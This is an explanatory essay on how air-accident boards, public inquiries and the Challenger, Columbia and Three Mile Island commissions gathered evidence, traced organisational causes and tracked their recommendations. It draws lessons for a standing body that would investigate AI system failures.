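# What independent disaster investigations have achieved, and what a standing body to investigate AI failures would need

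## What disaster investigations are for and how to judge them

A disaster investigation is an official attempt to find out what caused an event such as an air crash, a tower-block fire or a run of deaths in one hospital, and how to prevent it happening again. Most governments have several kinds of investigating body. Some are permanent, with their own laboratories and investigators on call; others consist of a judge and temporary staff who disband once the report is out. Ministers across the UK launched 63 public inquiries in the twenty years from 2005, up from 41 in the previous twenty, according to *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a report for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. People who want to learn from AI failures have had much less to work with. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that the public databases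 of AI incidents took aviation as their model but draw mainly on press reports, because they have no investigators of their own.

### Who investigates

One disaster can set off six kinds of proceeding, and several often run at once.

| Body | Who sets it up | What it may compel | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident board | The legislature, by permanent statute | Access to the site, wreckage, recordings, records and witnesses | A finding of cause, and safety recommendations |
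| Commission | A legislature, president or minister, for one event or problem | Depends on the founding law | A report, usually with recommendations |
| Public inquiry | A minister | Witnesses and documents if it is statutory, nothing if it is not | Findings of fact, usually with recommendations |
| Regulator's enforcement case | The regulator | Whatever its own statute allows | A fine, or the suspension or loss of a licence |
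| Criminal investigation | Police, a prosecutor or an investigating judge | Evidence, by seizure if necessary | A charge, and perhaps a conviction and sentence |
| Company's own review | The company | Its own staff and records | Whatever the company decides to publish |

An accident board investigates accidents in one sector, or a few related ones, and recommends changes without regulating or punishing anyone. The best known is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States. Every EU member state must have one for civil aviation. *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) bars such a board from taking instructions from anyone and gives its lead investigator immediate access to the site and control of the flight recorders. The board's main product is a finding of cause, which the NTSB calls "probable cause". Under European law, naming the actions or conditions that led to a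 crash does not assign fault or liability for them. The board must also be independent of the aviation regulator, because regulators are sometimes part of the cause. When a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing in January 2024, the NTSB listed weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, as a contributing factor.

Commissions are temporary. The standard American example is the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001. The British and Commonwealth version is the public inquiry, usually led by a judge, and in Australia the strongest form is the royal commission. British ministers keep a good deal of control over inquiries. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister decides whether to hold an inquiry, appoints the chair and the other members, and writes the terms of reference. The minister may later amend those terms, and may also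 suspend the inquiry or end it early after giving Parliament notice with reasons. Within the terms of reference, the chair can order people to give evidence or produce documents, and anyone who ignores an order without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. Inquiries outside the Act lack these powers and rely on voluntary cooperation. Ministers sometimes choose that form for speed, then find that they need the powers and have to convert the inquiry, which takes time. This happened with the inquiry into the Post Office's wrongful prosecutions of its branch managers.

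Accident boards, commissions and inquiries cannot convict or fine anybody the way courts and regulators can. The FAA, for instance, may suspend or revoke a pilot's or airline's certificate, or impose a civil penalty. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular person broke a particular law, so much of what causes a typical accident, such as a confusing manual or an inadequate maintenance budget, never comes up.

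The company's own review is usually the quickest and the closest to the evidence, but the least independent. Most reviews of AI incidents have been of this kind, and even these are rare. Since 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database, one of the largest collections of AI incidents, have tagged public responses from the developers or users of the systems involved. Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of new incidents, ranging from a blog post to a formal investigation. They mention one incident, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, where a researcher used public reports to identify 24 separate sources of risk. That detail was available because official bodies had investigated the crash as a transport accident.

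### Aims that compete

According to agendaNi's *Intricacies of inquiry*, Geoffrey Howe, a former British foreign secretary, told a parliamentary committee in 2004 that an inquiry may serve six functions: establishing facts, drawing lessons, offering catharsis, reassuring the public, holding people to account, and serving a wider political agenda for the government. Few inquiries can do all of this, because some of the aims conflict.

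Prevention and accountability are the aims that conflict most sharply. To prevent the next accident, an investigator needs a mechanic who skipped a step to admit it, but the mechanic has good reason to keep quiet if a prosecutor may read the answer. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2011) warned that witnesses in British inquiries who fear a charge may be less frank, or may refuse to answer so as not to incriminate themselves. Legislators have ranked the two aims differently. A British minister may suspend an inquiry until a trial is over, whereas in European aviation the safety investigation continues alongside the criminal one. The safety investigators must ask the judicial authorities before running a laboratory test that would alter or destroy evidence, but they may go ahead if there is no agreement within two weeks.

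British inquiries are not officially meant to assign blame either. According to the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, their purpose is to restore confidence and prevent a recurrence, "not to establish liability or to punish anyone". In practice, inquiries seem to drift from this purpose. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025), a review of 57 academic works, cites one scholar who calls inquiries "trials in disguise" and reports a recurring complaint that they use courtroom practices, including cross-examination, without all of a court's protections for the person being questioned.

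Openness involves a similar trade-off. Public hearings produce a record that people can check and avoid the suspicion that secrecy creates, but witnesses may speak less candidly and whistleblowers risk retaliation. Victims often want public hearings, though. Goodwin and colleagues cite interviews around an inquiry into a British immigration removal centre, in which participants valued the inquiry as a place of acknowledgement and justice. Air accident reports in the EU must protect the anonymity of everyone involved, so they give bereaved families little of either.

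Scholars also often charge that an inquiry lets a government look busy while it postpones a decision. This may not be right in every case. One dissenter in the same review doubts that a government can bury an issue by holding hearings that lead the news. A minister who sets up an independent inquiry also gives up control of what it finds.

The investigations of Covid-19 show how an inquiry's aim shapes its work. The Dutch Safety Board, whose legal purpose is to prevent future occurrences or limit their consequences, concentrated on lessons and held no public evidence sessions. The UK inquiry has to produce a factual account of the response in four nations as well as lessons for the next pandemic. By December 2025, McKee and colleagues report, it had held more than 200 days of public hearings and cost over £192 million, with the final report due in 2027 at the earliest. The Dutch method is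 better for producing lessons quickly, but a family that wanted to see a minister questioned in public would have preferred the British one. Some inquiries pursue the two aims in separate stages. After contaminated water caused an E. coli outbreak in Walkerton, Canada, in 2000, the inquiry first heard victims and assigned blame, then examined the safety of drinking water in a second part. Ireton, a legal scholar who has compared British and Australian practice, recommends that governments decide at the outset whether an inquiry is mainly forensic, about policy, or about truth-telling.

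### From an event to less harm

An investigation meant to prevent disasters has to go through eight steps before anyone is safer. European aviation law is a convenient example because it regulates most of these steps.

1. Notification. Somebody tells the investigators. In European aviation anyone involved who knows of an accident or serious incident must do so without delay. This matters most for a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, since there may be no wreckage to give it away.
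2. Decision to investigate. For most aircraft accidents and serious incidents in the EU this is automatic. For a British public inquiry it is a political choice, and the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988 never got one.
3. Evidence. Investigators secure the site, the recordings and the documents, and interview witnesses.
4. Cause. They work out what led to the event, including conditions that had been in place for years.
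5. Recommendation. They propose a change to somebody able to make it. European boards may do this at any stage and need not wait for the final report.
6. Acceptance. The addressee says it agrees. European addressees have 90 days to report what they have done or plan to do, or why they will do nothing, and the board then has 60 days to judge whether the reply is adequate.
7. Implementation. The addressee has made the change.
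8. Effect. The change has reduced the frequency or severity of the harm it was aimed at.

*Increasing the Learning Potential from Events* (Drupsteen, Bos and colleagues, 2013) likewise treats learning as a process that starts with an incident report and finishes only when someone verifies the effect. OSHwiki, a reference site on workplace safety, notes that researchers have written most about analysing incidents, which is only the middle of the process. European law has a similar gap. Those who receive a recommendation must monitor their own progress on it, but nobody has a deadline for finding out whether accidents became rarer.

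### One record, six success rates

Acceptance, implementation and effect are easy to confuse, which can make an investigating body look much more successful than it is. Suppose a board issues 100 recommendations. The recipients accept 80 and reject 20. Some years later, they have implemented 50 of the 80, and the other 30 are still pending. Of the 50 changes, 20 have had a measured effect.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
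|---|---|---|
| Acceptances, out of all recommendations | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Implementations, out of closed cases (50 done, 20 rejected) | 50 of 70 | 71% |
| Implementations, out of acceptances | 50 of 80 | 63% |
| Implementations, out of all recommendations | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Measured effects, out of implementations | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Measured effects, out of all recommendations | 20 of 100 | 20% |

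Every line is correct, but the board's press office would cite the first and its critics the last. The 20% figure is an incomplete measure of the board's success. Some of the 30 changes without a measured effect will have failed, but others may guard against events so rare that it would take decades to tell whether they work. A count also gives every recommendation the same weight, although one of the 20 may have saved more lives than the other 19 together.

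Real figures need the same care. The headline figure in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* is that addressees have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed. Like the 71% in the invented case, this leaves out open cases. In 2025 the board closed 43 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, 36 of them (84%) as acceptable. At the end of that year, another 197 recommendations to the same agencies were still open with a response the board had graded unacceptable. These had built up over many years, so it would be unfair simply to add them to one year's total, but a reader who saw only the 84% would not know about them.

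Three further problems affect almost any such figure, however careful the arithmetic.

Easy recommendations raise a board's implementation rate. If the invented board had also asked for 100 leaflets and got them all, its rate would have risen from 50% to 75%, with no more effects than before. The NTSB report contains a mild real example. It lists as adopted a recommendation that the pipeline regulator issue a bulletin encouraging operators to use safety management systems. The regulator issued the bulletin in March 2025, which counts as full implementation whether or not any operator changed anything. Investigators can also start favouring practical fixes earlier, during the analysis. Researchers who interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden found that many investigations stopped at causes that already had a practical remedy, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of *What you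 find is not always what you fix*. But a high rate doesn't prove that a board was timid. Some inquiry chairs go to considerable trouble to check recommendations with the people who would have to carry them out, which should also raise the rate.

The bodies that receive recommendations also often judge for themselves whether they have carried them out. A British inquiry normally ceases to exist after it reports. The government has no duty to act on the inquiry's recommendations, and Goodwin and colleagues found no formal mechanism for reviewing the ones it accepts, so the department that promised a change is often the one that announces its completion. The Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* (2026) proposes a Council of Inquiries, reporting to Parliament, to do the checking. A permanent board is better placed because it can grade the replies itself, as the NTSB does, although it bases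 those grades largely on what the recipients write in their letters.

The hardest problem is that nobody observes what would have happened without the investigation. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, concedes the difficulty: "we measure success in what does not occur". Calling 20 of the invented recommendations effective assumes that somebody knew what would have happened without them. Disasters are rare, so chance alone would often produce a quiet decade after one. Frightened companies also make changes unprompted, and by the time a slow inquiry reports, others may have fixed much of what it examined. Counting recommendations can also understate what investigations achieve, because it misses improvements made without a formal recommendation. In 2025 the NTSB recorded 356 such improvements that it links to its work, which it calls "safety actions", and 131 new recommendations.

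The steps are the same when an AI system fails, though the evidence has less familiar names. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools, such as running programs or sending messages. Its transcript records its inputs, written reasoning, actions and their results, and is the nearest equivalent of a flight recorder. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent under test away from real systems. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once every copy is gone, nobody can run that model again.

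## How investigators get evidence and candid testimony

When an airliner crashes, people outside the investigation hold most of the evidence. The airline has the maintenance records, the manufacturer has the design data, and the crew, if they survived, know what they did and why. The NTSB can legally demand nearly all of this. It also relies on people volunteering information it would not know to ask for, and much of accident law exists to make that less risky for them.

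### From the first call to the final report

After an accident, the airline must notify the NTSB immediately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it must then preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its records, including internal memos about the accident, until the board takes them over or releases them. Until then, nobody may move wreckage except to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public. The NTSB has priority over other federal agencies unless somebody suspects a crime. If the event proves to be a criminal act, the FBI or local police take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

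After a major accident, the board sends a "go-team" of specialists from Washington, along with one of its five members, who acts as spokesperson. A career employee, the investigator-in-charge, runs the investigation. According to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), the team typically spends four to ten days at the site. Meanwhile, a separate group works on the recorders at headquarters.

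At the first meeting on site, the investigator-in-charge names the parties, which are organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident. They supply technical experts who work under the NTSB's direction. The parties usually include the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers and the unions. The FAA is a party by law, and nobody else has a right to take part. The board needs these experts because it has only about 400 staff, according to its paper *The Party System*, while the figures on its web pages for its aviation caseload range from 1,200 to 2,000 a year. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* says a single major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties.

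These experts work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator and covering one subject, such as the engines or air traffic control. Before leaving the site, every member signs the group's notes, and anyone who disagrees writes the objection on them. The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which each company expert must also sign, forbids withholding relevant information. It excludes lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The experts need permission to share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation.

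The group chairs later write factual reports. The parties check these for accuracy, and the board publishes them in an online file, the public docket. The board may also hold a hearing, at which NTSB staff, board members and parties question witnesses under oath. The parties can then submit proposed findings, which go into the docket, but NTSB staff analyze the evidence and draft the report without the parties. The five board members then vote on the probable cause at a public meeting where the parties may not address them. The board tries to finish within 12 to 24 months.

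### What the board can demand

Companies also have reason to cooperate because the NTSB can compel them to. Under the U.S. Code, the board may subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. If someone disobeys a subpoena, the board can seek an order from a federal district court, which may punish anyone who defies that order for contempt. Some investigating bodies have lacked this power, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks for the U.S. government.

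NTSB staff may also enter property where an accident happened or wreckage lies, and U.S. Code section 1134 lets them "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation" there. They can inspect any related record, process or facility during reasonable hours. Only the board decides who tests a part, how they test it and who watches, so a manufacturer that expects a lawsuit over a broken bolt can't test it first under conditions it chooses.

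In 2024 Congress gave the board the power to require operators, manufacturers and their suppliers to hand over recorded data, whatever the board needs to read it, and the design and performance data for running its own simulations. This power suits heavily computerised vehicles, and it means the board no longer has to accept a manufacturer's simulation of its own product. An outside investigator would need much the same access to rerun an AI model after a failure.

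### What the law protects

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. Under Annex 13, an investigation's sole objective is "the prevention of accidents and incidents", not apportioning blame or liability. American regulations likewise define an NTSB investigation as fact-finding with "no adverse parties".

A statement of purpose would not stop a lawyer from reading the report to a jury, so many countries add evidence protection, meaning legal limits on the use of investigation material in lawsuits, prosecutions or discipline. Under Annex 13, governments are to keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of other proceedings unless a competent authority decides that the value of disclosure outweighs the damage to future investigations.

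Under the main American rule, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of an NTSB accident report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over a matter the report mentions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) limits the rule to the report containing the board's determinations, such as probable cause, so litigants can still use the facts that investigators gathered. The rule also covers only damages suits and does not mention prosecutions.

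Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. The board cannot publish them, though it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. A judge can let a litigant have the recording only after reviewing it in private and deciding that a fair trial requires it.

| Material | Can the public see it? | Can it be used in a damages suit? |
|---|---|---|
| Report with probable cause | Yes | No |
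| Factual reports | Yes, in the docket | Yes |
| Cockpit recording | No | Only if a fair trial requires it, and under seal |
| Relevant parts of the cockpit transcript | Yes, at the hearing or with most of the other factual reports | Yes |
| Rest of the cockpit transcript | No | Only if the recording is unavailable and a fair trial requires it, and under seal |
| Trade secrets | Only to protect health and safety, normally after notice to the owner | Under a court order that keeps them confidential |

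Witnesses get less protection than cockpit audio, which is kept secret. A witness may bring one representative to an interview. This can be a lawyer, but the lawyer can't add to the testimony or argue the employer's case. The rules don't guarantee immunity, and the board may publish a summary of the interview, although the witness can object. The FAA, which can suspend a pilot's certificate, is also a party to the investigation. Pilots therefore have good reason to choose their words carefully in interviews. In September 2026, an Amazon Air cargo plane overran a runway in Miami and five people died. The board expected to interview the two pilots, according to ABC News' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026).

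### The argument over evidence protection

Witnesses may keep quiet for fear of prosecution, and supporters also worry that companies which fear lawsuits will send lawyers instead of engineers. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine industries and found that few pursue both learning and accountability. They suggest separate systems for the two aims. Companies also worry about competitors, so the NTSB must give at least ten days' notice before it discloses information that a company has marked as confidential.

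The bar on using reports in court probably also keeps the investigation more honest. Without it, a sentence about probable cause could decide a billion-dollar lawsuit, and every party would fight over its wording from the first day. Although juries don't see the finding, the parties still have some incentive to fight over it, because it makes headlines and may influence settlements.

The case against protection is that it can help wrongdoers at the expense of victims. A family that sues an airline has to pay experts to prove a cause that a public body has already established, which may benefit managers who ignored warnings.

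Supporters reply that victims still have the docket and can question witnesses and obtain documents through the courts. Once the board lifts its restrictions, the certification also stops companies from claiming legal privilege over records they received through the investigation. A prosecutor can collect evidence separately. The bar also applies to companies, so an airline can't show a jury a report that clears it.

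These replies answer most of the objection, but not the part about timing. The manufacturer's engineers examine the wreckage in the first week, while the family's experts have to wait for the docket. The engineers are not allowed to prepare for litigation while they are there, but they will still remember what they saw.

How much candour the protection buys is hard to say. Nobody can investigate the same crash twice, once with protection and once without.

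### Reporting near misses in confidence

Investigators depend on candour even more for near misses than for accidents, since the crew may be the only people who know that anything happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. A United crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

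The FAA opened a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's analysts may phone the person who filed the report for more detail. They then remove names and other identifying information, return the identification slip as proof of filing, and add the account to a public database.

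The immunity has two parts. Federal aviation regulations forbid the FAA to use a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case. And if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it will not fine the person or suspend the certificate, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and does not call the person's competence into question;
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days, normally counted from the violation;
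- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

The immunity waives only the FAA's penalties for honest mistakes. The FAA can still make a finding of violation, which stays on the person's record, and the immunity does not bind employers or civil courts. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of these to the authorities.

Voluntary reporting has spread, and Wei and Heim count at least eight programmes that the FAA runs for different groups of aviation workers. They also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Hardly anyone gets into trouble for a wildlife collision, though, and reporting is likely to be patchier for errors that embarrass the person reporting them. Voluntary reports can show that a hazard exists, but they are a poor guide to how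 common it is.

### The party system's conflict of interest

The companies that supply the NTSB's experts are often the ones that victims will sue. Salon (1999) reported that critics considered this the board's glaring weakness. Defenders replied that the findings are balanced because every participant has a conflict of interest. An engine maker will readily point out the airline's poor maintenance, and the airline will do the same with the engine maker's mistakes.

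This works when one party can see what another is hiding. It failed in the investigation of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off New York in 1996. Boeing told investigators that it had no studies on whether vapour in the centre fuel tank could ignite. It later emerged that the company had withheld a study of military versions of the 747. No rival could have exposed this, because the study was in Boeing's files.

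The board's chairman, Jim Hall, then commissioned an outside review from RAND, a research institute. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system was key to the board's work and that the parties were uniquely able to explain their own aircraft and operations. They accepted that the conflict of interest could damage an investigation, or at least public trust in it. They recommended keeping the system but strengthening it, partly by bringing in more experts with no stake in the outcome. That seems right for a board with so few staff, although it leaves the companies in control of much of what the board learns.

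The NTSB's revised *Investigation Procedures* (2017) now requires a party that reviews its own practices because of an accident to tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings. This rule would not have required Boeing to disclose its study, because the accident did not prompt it. To get older documents, the board still depends on the general ban on withholding information and on knowing what to subpoena.

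The NTSB's penalties for a party that breaks the rules are also weak. During the investigation of the Alaska Airlines door plug, a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished investigative information and speculated about the cause. The NTSB's letter to Boeing's chief executive recalled that the board had already warned the company in March 2024 to protect such information. *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (NTSB, 2024) announced restrictions on Boeing's part in the investigation, including a bar on questioning other participants at the hearing. The board also said it would pass details of the disclosures to the Justice Department's fraud section, but it did not remove Boeing as a party. ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* pointed out that the board had no power to fine the company and may have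 needed its employees' expertise too much to expel it.

### Cockpit audio from a picture

In May 2026 the board accidentally broke its own rule on cockpit audio. UPS Flight 2976, a cargo plane, had lost an engine and crashed while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, killing the three crew and twelve people on the ground. The cockpit recording contained a high-pitched ringing that investigators could not identify, so they analysed it with a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency in a sound is over time. When the board held its hearing, it put the image in the docket with the written transcript.

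Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, suggested online that someone could turn the image back into sound. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* reports that John McElhone, who makes electrical turbines and knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with an AI coding tool. He did not post the result, but others posted theirs. A spectrogram usually leaves out some of the original sound, so software has to estimate the rest, and the NTSB's *Docket Status* called the results "approximations". They were good enough for Manley to remark on how calm the pilots sounded. Homendy, the board's chair, called posts that used the audio "disgusting" and asked social media companies to remove them.

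The board took its entire docket system offline, which cut off public access to thousands of investigations. By 30 May it had restored access to most, but 41 were still under review. The shutdown came at an awkward time, because a 2024 law in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* gave the board until 16 May 2026 to put every public docket online, however old.

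McElhone thought a programmer could have done the same by hand, only much more slowly. AI mattered because it let anyone who was curious use the method. Congress first restricted the release of cockpit recordings in 1982, U.S. Congress records show, and the law still distinguishes between a recording, which the board must keep secret, and a transcript, which it must partly publish. An image that software can convert back into a recording fits neither category. An agency that publishes technical evidence now has to consider what somebody could reconstruct from it, and reconsider its old files whenever the tools improve.

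Keeping all such images secret would be the safest policy, but it would prevent outsiders from helping to interpret them. At the end of May investigators still did not know what had made the ringing sound, and an outsider who saw the spectrogram might have recognised it.

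## How commissions found organisational causes, and whether the organisations changed

Investigators who have the wreckage and recordings can often identify the failed part within weeks. Deciding how far to trace the causes beyond that part is harder. Many investigations stop too early, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. They find the technical fault and the person closest to it, such as a worker who forgot to insert a bolt. The organisation then fixes the part, retrains or replaces the worker, and believes the problem is solved.

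A disaster can have a long chain of causes. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. Senior managers launched despite the cold because they had not heard the engineers' objections, and NASA was in a hurry because the country relied heavily on the shuttle to reach space. An investigator could stop at any of these causes, or go back further to the politicians who approved a compromised design in 1972.

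A stopping rule is whatever ends the search for causes. Investigators may stop at the first cause with a practical remedy, as many of the Swedish investigators mentioned earlier did, when the evidence runs out, or at the limit of their remit. NASA is a good test of whether going further helps, because two commissions investigated it 17 years apart.

### Challenger: from a rubber seal to a launch decision

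President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident six days after the accident, which killed all seven crew. It became known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, the former secretary of state William Rogers. By June it had established that the physical cause was hot gas blowing past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of the right-hand booster.

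The commission also reconstructed the decision to launch. The afternoon before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). They doubted that the O-rings would seal, and the company advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol held a teleconference that evening with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice, although their engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, a project manager at Marshall, told the commission he had decided not to take the matter to the next level of management. The officials who gave final approval therefore didn't know about the argument. They also didn't know that Marshall had formally restricted launches because of earlier seal damage, then waived the restriction six times in a row.

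The Rogers Commission found only one O-ring problem in this type of joint during the shuttle's first nine flights, but more than half of the next sixteen flights, ending with Challenger's last, had one. Nobody in the safety programme had analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, conceded that anyone who had assembled the data properly would have seen it at once.

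The commission called NASA's safety programme "silent". The agency's chief engineer was responsible for safety across NASA and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

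### What NASA changed, and what it left alone

NASA accepted the commission's recommendations in July 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blames Shuttle Disaster on Poor Design, Management* reported that the agency had begun work on several of them before the commission's report came out, so the commission wasn't responsible for all the changes that followed. The shuttle flew again 32 months after the accident, with a redesigned booster joint.

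The organisational recommendations fared less well. The table compares them with what the Columbia board asked for in 2003.

| Problem | Rogers Commission, 1986 | What NASA did | Columbia board, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed hardware | Redesign the booster joint | Redesigned and tested it before flying again | Eliminate debris from the fuel tank |
| Weak safety staff | Create an independent headquarters office with direct authority over safety | Created the office without direct authority | Give the office direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, and its own funding |
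| Divided management | Give the shuttle's programme manager control of funding and work at NASA's centres | Moved shuttle management to headquarters | Give independent engineers control of technical requirements and waivers |
| Schedule pressure | Match the flight rate to resources | Later tied launches to deadlines for the space station | Match the flight schedule to resources |

The second row is the most damaging for NASA. The Rogers Commission had asked for an office with "direct authority", but NASA created one that mainly set policy and gave advice. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that NASA had still not centralised the funding.

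The third row shows a Rogers Commission remedy that was sensible but may have made the Columbia accident a little more likely. The commission wanted a stronger programme manager because important information had been bypassing that office. The Columbia board later objected that the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, safety and waivers, with nobody outside it to act as a check.

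### Columbia: from a piece of foam to a schedule

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam insulation from the fuel tank had hit the shuttle's wing 82 seconds after launch. The commission that investigated the accident was temporary, although it was called a board.

The Columbia board found that foam, which was not supposed to come off the tank at all, had come off the same part on about 10% of the flights for which images existed. After each safe landing, engineers became more confident that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece struck a booster. Managers had classified earlier losses from this part of the tank as anomalies, but gave this one a lower status. They set a deadline for dealing with it, then let the deadline slip until after Columbia had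 flown.

While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the damage, and managers refused. The team then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without images that might have shown it. The Rogers Commission had criticised NASA in 1986 for similarly requiring Thiokol to prove that a launch was unsafe. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. Their briefing lasted 40 minutes, but the managers in charge of the mission got a three-minute version, and the safety staff in these meetings hardly spoke.

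The board traced this behaviour to money and deadlines. The shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA had handed much of the work, including safety inspections, to contractors. Managers were also trying to launch a section of the space station by February 2004, and delays had used up all the spare time in the schedule. The board told the White House and Congress to take responsibility for their part in this.

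### Had the old causes returned?

The board's most serious claim was that the institutional causes of Challenger "have not been fixed". NASA officials objected that since Challenger even junior employees could raise concerns that would stop a launch, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*. Despite this formal change, the review before the next launch accepted a weak argument for flying after the October foam strike. The official who chaired the mission's management team later called that argument "lousy" in an email.

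Before the Challenger accident, engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, but the board investigating Columbia found nothing similar about foam. NASA had also grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts, so with the same culture and budget it could stop flying when it recognised a danger. Its culture therefore did not make an accident inevitable, and the board had to explain why NASA considered foam a maintenance problem.

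The board's claim is strongest on safety authority, which NASA never fixed. The board found that NASA had made many of the recommended changes to communication and management, but that later managers had undone them. An inspector could have caught the missing safety authority in the first year, but catching the reversals would have required someone to keep checking through the 1990s. The Rogers Commission had asked NASA to report on its own progress only once, after a year.

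Several outside groups reviewed the shuttle programme in later years, but none of them could stop a launch. In 1996 a permanent advisory panel concluded that the move to a single main contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after some close calls, another team warned that NASA was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk.

### Twelve out of fifteen

The Columbia board made 29 recommendations and wanted 15 of them carried out before the shuttle flew again. NASA's administrator appointed a group of outside experts, the Return to Flight Task Group, to check. In 2005 the group concluded that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15. Astronomy's *Panel* (2005) reported that the three NASA had not fully met were the ones most closely related to the accident: stopping debris from the tank, hardening the shuttle against impacts, and being able to repair it in orbit.

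NASA fell short partly because of the board's wording, which asked it to eliminate debris. That may have been impossible, and the task group wrote that the tank "will always shed debris". *Board* (Harwood, 2005) reports that panel members thought NASA had worked hard and understood the risk of debris much better than before. The chairman, a former shuttle pilot, said he would be willing to fly. *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work* reports that several pieces too large to be safe came off on the next flight, in July 2005. The engineers had expected nothing much bigger than a marshmallow.

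Seven members of the group, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), warned in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that a list of completed recommendations could leave a misleading "impression of accomplishment". They thought NASA's leaders had tolerated, and even encouraged, a lack of rigour in managing the work. The scorecard could hardly have shown this, because the board's main organisational reforms were not among the 15 conditions, and NASA only had to produce a plan for them before flying.

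NASA had a third test in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station but its thrusters malfunctioned. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. An investigation team that NASA set up found leadership and cultural failures as well as faulty hardware. Aerospace America reported that one of the organisational causes was NASA's hands-off approach to overseeing Boeing, which left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in February 2026 that the agency should have declared a serious mishap from the start. He blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026).

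This sounds a lot like 2003, although Isaacman was criticising decisions made before he took over. One important difference was that this time NASA had doubts about a spacecraft while people were depending on it, and chose another way to bring them home.

### Three Mile Island: an industry that policed itself

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reported that the commission blamed "people-related problems and not equipment problems". The commission mostly meant the institutions that had prepared the operators badly. According to Time, it put only a little of the blame on the control room staff, whose training it called "shallow" and "deficient".

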